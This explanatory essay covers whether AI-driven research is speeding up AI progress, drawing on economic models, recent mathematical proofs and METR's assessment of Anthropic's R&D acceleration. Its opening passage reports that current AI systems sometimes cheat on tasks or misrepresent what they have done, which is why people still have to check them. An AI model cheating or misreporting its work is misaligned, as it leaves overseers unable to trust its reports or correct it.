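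Companies also choose to keep some of the remaining human work. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to check them. A company could go faster by checking less. How much human judgement slows research therefore depends partly on how much risk companies choose to accept.

### What an experiment could settle

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that this debate needs experiments, because past data can't show what happens when labour grows a thousandfold but compute doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they could go with twice the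 researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers probably couldn't help much with estimating ρ. With equal weights, twice the researchers and the same compute would make research 1.37 times faster if ρ is −0.5 and 1.41 times faster if it is 0. Nobody can estimate their own team's progress precisely enough to tell these apart, even though adding labour could never make research more than four times faster in the first case and has no such limit in the second. With a hundred times the labour, research would be 3.3 times faster in the first case and 10 times faster in the second, a difference a company could easily detect. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but a large one could give a few teams a hundred times as many AI agents and leave their compute for experiments unchanged.

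## Can AI become superhuman without rapid overall progress?

AI can become superhuman without improving any faster than it used to, because "superhuman" describes how good AI is at something compared with the best people, while "rapid" describes how quickly it is getting better. Steady progress might be enough to pass human level. Progress might also speed up only on work that is easy to check, or a short burst might carry AI past the best people and then end.

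### A steady trend can pass human level

In a hypothetical example, an index of AI ability starts at 150 and rises by 15 points a year. The best people would score 165 at programming, 195 at accountancy, 225 at medicine and 300 at running a company. AI passes the best programmers after one year, the accountants after three, the doctors after five and the chief executives after ten. It becomes superhuman at all four while improving at a constant rate.

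The same trend can look like a leap to someone who watches a single hard problem. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches at Yale, points out in his Korea Times column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI called its models good at grade-school mathematics only three years before it announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For the last two of those years, the best ECI score rose in a nearly straight line. Even when ability rises smoothly, one model may solve a problem that was slightly too hard for the model before it.

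Once AI is better than people at AI research, it ought to speed up its own improvement, which makes a steady trend less plausible. But ideas also get harder to find. Mukunda cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Superhuman AI researchers might likewise only keep progress on its existing trend, though it would be much slower without them.

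For that to last, AI's research effort would have to grow just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research for years. This balance was easier to keep in chips, where companies could hire roughly as many people as the next doubling required. It would be more of a coincidence with an AI workforce that might grow a hundredfold within a few years.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues use their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities to show how AI research could accelerate while AI's effect on the economy did not. In their model, better algorithms raise both kinds of capability, but only narrow capabilities help to find the next algorithm. The condition for algorithmic efficiency to keep accelerating is the same as before, except that it counts only narrow capabilities, not broad ones.

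For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition has an extra term:

direct effect of past algorithms + narrow capability loop + superelasticity > 1

The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The superelasticity is the percentage by which the pass-through changes when efficiency rises by 1%. If the superelasticity is negative, each 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities by a smaller percentage than the one before.

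In an invented example, the first two terms add up to 1.3, so algorithmic progress accelerates. The superelasticity is −0.5, which brings the total for broad capabilities down to 0.8. The table shows what happens as efficiency rises, with everything set to 1 at the start:

| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Pass-through | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
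| 10 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

By the last row, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing at only 40% of their original rate. With a superelasticity of −0.3, the two effects would cancel, and broad capabilities would grow at a constant rate.

Cunningham and colleagues think the pass-through could fall if today's methods are enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data holds AI back in other practical work. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate sooner than broad ones, and describe a possible world with solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

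The data on overall capability don't show such a fall yet. ECI scores have risen by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in training compute across many orders of magnitude, so Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity for overall capability is close to zero. This offers only limited reassurance about broad capabilities. Benchmarks need gradable answers, so the ECI probably gives too much weight to work that is easy to check. The guess also assumes that better algorithms affect capability in the same way as more compute, which the experiments on older model designs call into question.

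### A burst that ends

Cunningham and colleagues' example of a "growth spurt" shows how a burst of progress could end. Training involves two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency, A, is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process uses one unit of compute at first, or two in total. If AI makes the second process ten times more efficient, the total falls to 1.1 units, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold:

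| Gain in the second process | Total compute needed | Overall gain | Effect of a further 1% gain in the second process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 1.3-fold | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 1.1 | 1.8-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.01 | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2-fold | 0 |

The first tenfold gain provides most of the benefit. Each later improvement adds so little to AI's overall capability that AI barely gets better at finding the next one, and the feedback loop fades. If human researchers keep improving the first process, overall efficiency continues to rise at their pace.

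Some processes also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency.

How much AI advances during a burst depends on how much of the work AI can't improve. If doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling compute, it adds about 4.5 ECI points, equal to four months of progress at the recent pace. If the process that AI can't improve used only 1% of the compute, efficiency could rise up to 100-fold, adding about 30 points, or a little over two years of progress. A burst of that size could easily take AI past the best people in several fields.

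Another burst of progress could follow if AI learned to improve the process that was holding it back. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Progress might therefore come in bursts separated by slower periods.

### How much could superhuman thinking speed up research?

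A superhuman AI researcher might still have little effect on the pace of a field. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) presents a model of this that applies to any field, from cancer drugs to software. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones of the Jones equation.) In the model, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly tasks bottleneck one another.

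Jones measures the bottlenecks with a parameter, θ (theta), which plays the same role as ρ in the substitution function for labour and compute. When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of all the tasks' outputs, an average in which the lowest numbers count most. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. They compared teams of people with different abilities, so the estimate may not apply to machines.

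With θ at −1 and AI that is infinitely productive at its share of the work, the largest possible speed-up is

1 / (h × q)²

Here h is the share of research spending that now goes to people, and q is the share of their present tasks that they would still do. In the United States and other rich countries, h is about two-thirds. That gives these limits:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
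|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80% | 56 |
| 90% | 225 |

In the first row, machines do only the tasks they do today, but infinitely well. Progress becomes 1.5 times as fast because a third of the work no longer holds it back. It becomes 1.5 times as fast again because the laboratory can spend its savings on the rest of the work. The second gain assumes that more good researchers are available at the same pay, which is reasonable for one laboratory but less so for a whole field.

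The same row also treats every machine as AI. Laboratories also spend money on microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which smarter software doesn't replace. If AI could do only half of what machines do now, the limit would fall from 2.25 to 1.44.

Full automation doesn't guarantee a speed-up either. If AI could do every research task but cost as much as people for the same output, each dollar of research spending would buy as much progress as before. Jones calculates that for progress to become ten times faster, AI would have to take over about 80% of human tasks and machines would have to become about ten times more productive. If AI took over only 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times more productive.

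Jones concludes that superhuman AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where almost all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. He cautions that in his own field, economics, a computer takes a minute to do calculations for a large statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

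Slow physical tests may be an even greater obstacle than the formula implies, because the formula includes costs but not time. If a new drug takes ten years and six of them are spent waiting to see how patients respond, even the fastest AI could only shorten the process to six years. Mukunda makes the same point about cancer research, since living systems can take years to respond to an experiment. But he also allows that greater intelligence might raise the success rate. If half of the drugs in trials worked instead of a tenth, the same trials would produce five times as many useful drugs, even though each still took years to test. Slow tests therefore limit how quickly AI could find a particular cure much more than how many cures it could find.

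Jones argues that bottlenecks also exist between fields. Overall productivity depends more on the parts of the economy that improve slowly than on those that improve quickly, so a huge acceleration in software might barely show up in national statistics. He adds that a modest effect could still matter a great deal. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15.

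### Mathematics compared with other work

The strongest evidence of superhuman ability comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude's help. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how outside specialists certified the proof within a day. Few scientific results have been checked so thoroughly so quickly. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checking programs written in different languages accepted it.

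Evidence for other recent claims varies a great deal:

| Claim | Who has checked it |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Outside specialists, using several independent programs |
| A more general version of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge announced it, but the specialists certified only the original version |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | OpenAI published a Lean proof, and outside mathematicians believe it is correct |
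| A stronger Navier–Stokes result, November 2026 | Nobody outside the team when it was announced |
| AI beats people at optimisation problems in AI research | AI companies, in their own tests |
| AI has had no effect on most firms' productivity | Executives, from their own impressions |

The September result comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes the status of the two November claims.

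These results don't quite show that AI can do mathematics that people can't. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although he has said that Claude often "outpaced" him. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and others are still checking it. Mathematicians were also close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI's model solved it in 88 hours. AI's advantage in speed is therefore clearer than any advantage in what it can eventually discover.

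Even within mathematics, AI is much better at the part a computer can check. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who believes OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is correct but says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much." No human yet fully understands the Riemann proof either. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't easily judge whether the proof gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. Those ideas are a large part of why mathematicians value such problems.

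AI is similarly uneven at programming and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People often misjudge their own productivity, so these estimates are much weaker evidence than a certified proof.

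AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning AI system, has enormously improved one step in biological research, predicting the shapes of proteins. Jones argues that it hasn't by itself sped up drug design very much, because so many other steps remain.

The effect on ordinary firms is even smaller. In the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten had seen no effect. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years but output by only 0.8%, which implies slightly fewer workers. The survey doesn't show whether AI isn't good enough for most of a firm's work or firms haven't yet learned to use it. It also covers a period when most of the available models were far weaker than those behind the recent proofs.

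An acceleration limited to narrow capabilities would produce this pattern, but a steady trend that happened to reach mathematics first would look much the same. The speed of the mathematical results is some evidence of a real acceleration. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that only six months passed between the first time a language model solved a fairly famous problem and the Riemann proof. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Their surprise shows that they underestimated AI, but not necessarily that its progress had sped up.

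### Could narrow progress become general?

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a gap between narrow and broad capabilities could quickly close. A system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, or to keep updating its weights (the adjustable numbers set during training) while people use it. A model that could learn on the job might pick up accountancy much as a new employee does. The narrow acceleration would then, after a delay, make progress possible in everything else.

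Experts disagree about whether the Riemann proof brings this closer. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI's dangers, sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But the article also considers that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof doesn't settle the matter, because a mathematician can check an idea by reasoning alone, whereas an AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a new learning method works.

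The best evidence for general progress would be a learning method, discovered mostly by AI, that let models master unfamiliar jobs from far fewer examples. Another sign would be scores on hard-to-check work starting to rise as fast as scores in mathematics, without developers buying much more training data for that work. If mathematics scores kept rising much faster for several years while every new job still needed its own training data, we could reasonably conclude that the pass-through was falling. A gap of a few months would mean little, since a new method has to wait for the next large training run.

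### Rapid progress without superhuman ability

The reverse is also possible. An index can rise very quickly because AI is catching up in its weakest areas, even if it doesn't surpass the best people at anything. In this invented example, the best human scores 100 at each kind of work:

| Ability | At the start | After catching up | After a breakthrough in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 96 | 130 |
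| Programming | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Using office software | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Planning a long project | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Laboratory work | 20 | 67 | 20 |
| Ordinary average | 55 | 80 | 62 |
| Harmonic mean | 38 | 78 | 39 |

Catching up raises the ordinary average by 25 points without making AI superhuman at anything. The breakthrough makes AI far better than any human mathematician but raises the average by only 7 points. Epoch AI calculates the ECI differently, but catching up could also raise it quickly.

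If a project needs all five abilities and a weakness in one holds back the others, the harmonic mean better indicates how useful the AI is. Catching up doubles that mean, which the breakthrough hardly changes. An AI system with no superhuman abilities could therefore change the economy more than one that had solved the most famous problem in mathematics.

Revenue from automating office work is well suited to improving AI's weak areas, because developers can use it to hire people to demonstrate the work that AI does badly. But demonstrations become less useful as AI approaches the level of the people giving them. An index of AI capabilities could rise faster for a few years only because AI was catching up with people in these areas, then slow down again as fewer weak areas remained.

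## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

An index of AI capabilities can also keep rising at its old rate while the way companies build AI changes almost completely. For much of 2026 this seemed to be happening. Companies reported that AI was doing a fast-growing share of their research, yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about as quickly as before:

| Measure | Measured by | Earlier value | Later value |
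|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | Anthropic | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of research and development that AI led | Anthropic | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Share of research compute used to run coding models | OpenAI | Set to 1, January 2026 | 100, July 2026 |
| Best ECI score | Epoch AI | 150, August 2025 | 167, September 2026 |

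Chan and colleagues report the figures from Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues report the one from OpenAI. The best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the whole period since September 2024, and the choice of start and end dates could easily explain the difference.

### What the companies and the tests count

None of the companies' own figures measures the speed of research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, in the second row, comes closest. It measures the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision from people, which is 26%. If AI did that work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. But the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that in the same data AI leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and does none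 of it entirely alone. Most of any speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

Coding models must have used at most 1% of OpenAI's research compute in January, because their share then grew a hundredfold and can't exceed 100%. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI now considers AI programmers worth much more compute, but it isn't good evidence of how much they contribute.

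Capability tests have problems too. METR originally estimated that its time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but this was based on only six data points. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year.

Then the models became too good for METR's test. To estimate the limit of a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. According to Understanding AI, this made it unclear whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore became imprecise while AI was taking over much more of the research.

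The acceleration of 2024, which came mostly from reasoning models, is much better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures sped up: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Automated research can't have contributed much to this acceleration, because AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025.

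By spring 2026, many people suspected a new acceleration had begun. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the much stronger Mythos followed two months later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. Mythos was only one data point, and Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of compute, which the company couldn't keep increasing at the same rate.

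### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provided much better evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

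METR's central estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the ECI, is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gives 1.4.

The estimate depends partly on three unreleased Anthropic models, which raised it from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to about 1.9. Anthropic finished training the three models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with public models alone, you could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models make that argument very hard to sustain.

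METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That mostly answers Todd's concern, and it implies that algorithms and data must have improved more than 1.9 times as fast. The ECI rises by roughly equal amounts each time effective compute doubles. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, as in the industry as a whole, and algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold. Each estimate of the acceleration then requires the following change in algorithms:

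| Speed-up in the index | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithmic progress compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 1 |
| 1.1 | 3.9-fold | 1.2 times as fast |
| 1.4 | 8.5-fold | 1.9 times as fast |
| 1.9 | 31-fold | 3.1 times as fast |

A 31-fold gain in one year might have happened, but it would be extraordinary, which is a reason to suspect that some of the 1.9 comes from the choice of tests and models.

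METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The scores for Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. If a company starts 10 points behind the best models and catches up within a year, while the best score rises by its usual 14 points, the company's own score rises by 24. That is 1.7 times as fast as the best score, which hasn't accelerated.

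Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision by saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat. That concern is fair, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

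Still, the estimate is close to what Anthropic had already said. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

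Separating AI's contribution from the total acceleration resolves part of the disagreement. With AI responsible for about 80% of the increase, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI hadn't doubled the pace of its research, even though the total pace had almost doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR still reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

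Even a speed-up of 1.4 would be high compared with recent forecasts. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. If METR's central estimate is right, one company is already almost halfway from the old rate to three times that rate.

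Several forecasters have since moved their predictions earlier. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives somewhat less than a 50% chance that AI capable of fully automating AI research arrives in 2027, and complains that people should have changed their minds months ago. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

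### Could the loop now sustain itself?

A company can progress twice as fast as before without any self-sustaining acceleration, because its staff and stock of chips are still growing. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used three numbers to estimate roughly whether progress would keep accelerating without that growth.

Cunningham and colleagues first estimate the returns to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The number of researchers and the compute for experiments have each grown about as fast, so they assume that total research effort has too. This puts the returns at 1, meaning that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency.

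In Epoch AI's data, 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so 1% more efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, an elasticity of 6.5.

The last number, the extra research effort from one more ECI point, is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

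1 × 6.5 × extra effort per ECI point > 1

Each point must therefore add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. At that value, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which increase research effort by 1% and so raise efficiency by another 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

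To see whether AI comes close, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code, and they assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that point. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That is well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The calculation also mixes two models, because the productivity figure is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

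METR's survey of technical workers gives lower figures. Instead of asking only how much faster AI made people, METR (2026) also asked how much more value they produced with the tools available around March 2026. These can differ a great deal, because people use AI for extra work that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. The workers' estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation then gives:

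| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Source of the figure | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | METR's survey, low end | 2% |
| 2-fold | METR's survey, high end | 4% |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's staff | 9% |
| 12-fold | Needed to reach the threshold | 15% |

Controlled experiments are more reliable than surveys, but the results so far are too noisy to help much. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with some of the same developers, who took 18% less time with AI, and with new recruits, who took 4% less. Neither later result is clearly different from no effect. The true gain may be considerably larger, because the experiment tended to lose the developers and tasks that AI helps most. If we take the change from 19% more time to 18% less at face value, and assume that the ECI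 rose by 10 points in between, the gain was about 4% per point, near the top of the survey's range.

All these figures also overstate the gain in total research effort, because a laboratory needs compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by only about 1.6, or 3% per ECI point.

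However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would reach the threshold only if the new model scored at most 4.5 ECI points more than Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't mean an equally faster company. But even if the estimates are badly exaggerated, the increase is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' view that each ECI point now adds more to research than it used to.

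### How much the threshold could move

The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency and research effort grow equally fast. Other estimates of either one change it a lot:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 32% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
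| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1 | 15% |

Research effort has probably grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, as they acknowledge. Suppose the inference compute that runs AI researchers makes up 10% of a laboratory's research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, while everything else tripled. Total effort would then have grown about 4.3-fold, and the threshold would rise to 20%. Self-sustaining acceleration would be further away, because the same progress took more effort.

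But the formula is only right when growth is steady. If AI researchers started work this spring and their discoveries will first appear in next year's models, we would count their effort before their results, which would make the returns to research look lower than they are.

The fourth row gives the opposite result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7%, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would pass it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a recent estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency grows that fast when later stages of training are included. However, tenfold growth in efficiency on top of 4.5-fold growth in training compute should raise the ECI by about 25 points a year, and the best score has gained only 14 to 16. Threefold growth in efficiency would give about 17 points, which fits much better. The industry therefore seems more likely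 than not to have been below the threshold in mid-2026, but nobody can estimate well how far below.

Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, are among the authors and can see data that outsiders can't, but the evidence in the paper is mostly public. They cite the automation shares, past estimates of the returns to research, and AI's progress from tasks of a few seconds in 2023 to AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days.

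Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September. According to Brinsa, he warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work on their successors, and he wanted companies to develop AI more slowly. Because he runs the company, he knows the evidence well but isn't a neutral judge of it, so METR's partial confirmation two months later is more reliable.

### Naam's case against an explosion

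Naam expects AI to keep improving very rapidly by the standards of other technologies, but argued in September that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, the fourfold gain implies that the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger, while METR's survey range implies about 3.6 to 7 times, which overlaps with Naam's figure. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how much to believe Anthropic's employees about their own productivity.

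His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed internal research tasks without help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the period as a whole. METR had estimated an 80% time horizon of three hours for Mythos Preview. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points double the time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol's should have been about four hours, 16 times as long as the models' time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks.

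Naam admits that the two kinds of task differ. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, which real research often lacks. This difference is also a good reply to an argument by Dwarkesh Patel. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Patel's view that AI research is similar enough to mathematics, where AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, that AI will soon surpass people at it just as suddenly. An automated researcher working ten times faster than a person, at all hours, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. But if models still need help with about a sixth of the quarter-hour tasks in a real laboratory, much of that work may be of little use without a person to correct it.

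However, OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how independently AI works than of how much it speeds up research. If an AI system does eight hours of work and a researcher spends ten minutes fixing it, the task counts as needing help, even though the researcher has saved most of a day. Staff may also give better models harder problems, which would keep the success rate flat while the models improved. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant and that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. If that kind of help was enough to make progress 1.6 times faster, AI can speed up progress substantially without being fully independent.

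Noahpinion also describes Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's economic version of the sceptical case. They agree that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam went further and saw no sign of acceleration. His article came out before METR's report, which is the best evidence against that claim, at least for one company.

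### Four ways to explain the straight line

The public index could have stayed on its trend for several reasons, and each should leave different traces elsewhere:

| Explanation | What else we should see | A measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for harder research | Much more research effort for the same progress | Teams without AI fall far below the old pace |
| The effect hasn't arrived yet | Unreleased models score above the old trend | Scores plotted by the date training ended |
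| The index misses the effect | Faster gains in cost, reliability or work that is hard to check | Repeated tests of those qualities over several generations |
| AI helps only a little | Similar progress whether or not researchers use AI | Teams without AI do almost as well |

If AI is making up for harder research, each unit of progress should take more effort than the last. The rising costs that Garicano and Imas describe fit this explanation, as does OpenAI's growing use of coding models. The timing fits less well, because research gets harder gradually, while the share of Anthropic's research that AI led rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

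A delay explains the timing better. People did most of the research behind the models released in early 2026, and a new idea must go through experiments, months of training and safety tests before it affects a public score. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are what we would expect if the effect were on its way. If so, the public index should rise clearly above its old trend during 2027, unless companies hold back their best models.

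But a delay can't fully explain the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, months before AI led even 1% of the company's research. AI was already writing a growing share of the code by then. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

The index could miss some kinds of progress. A company that uses its automated researchers to make a model ten times cheaper to run, or less likely to fail halfway through a long job, may gain hardly any ECI points. But METR's main worry is that the tests, which consist of tasks that are easy to check, could make AI's improvement look larger than it is in ordinary work. A very large unnoticed acceleration is unlikely, because it would have to be in areas where AI companies have a strong reason to publicize their results.

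The most natural reading of the 2025 experiments with developers was that AI helps only a little. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic unless the redacted evidence is misleading. It could still be true at other companies, since no outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The first and last explanations both predict a straight line on the public chart, so the chart can't distinguish them, but an experiment could. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR would find it extremely informative to compare the same researchers working with and without AI, though this is difficult to organise. A company could take AI away from a few randomly chosen teams for a month and measure how much less they got done. If they got half as much done as the other teams, AI would be contributing a great deal to keeping progress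 on its trend.

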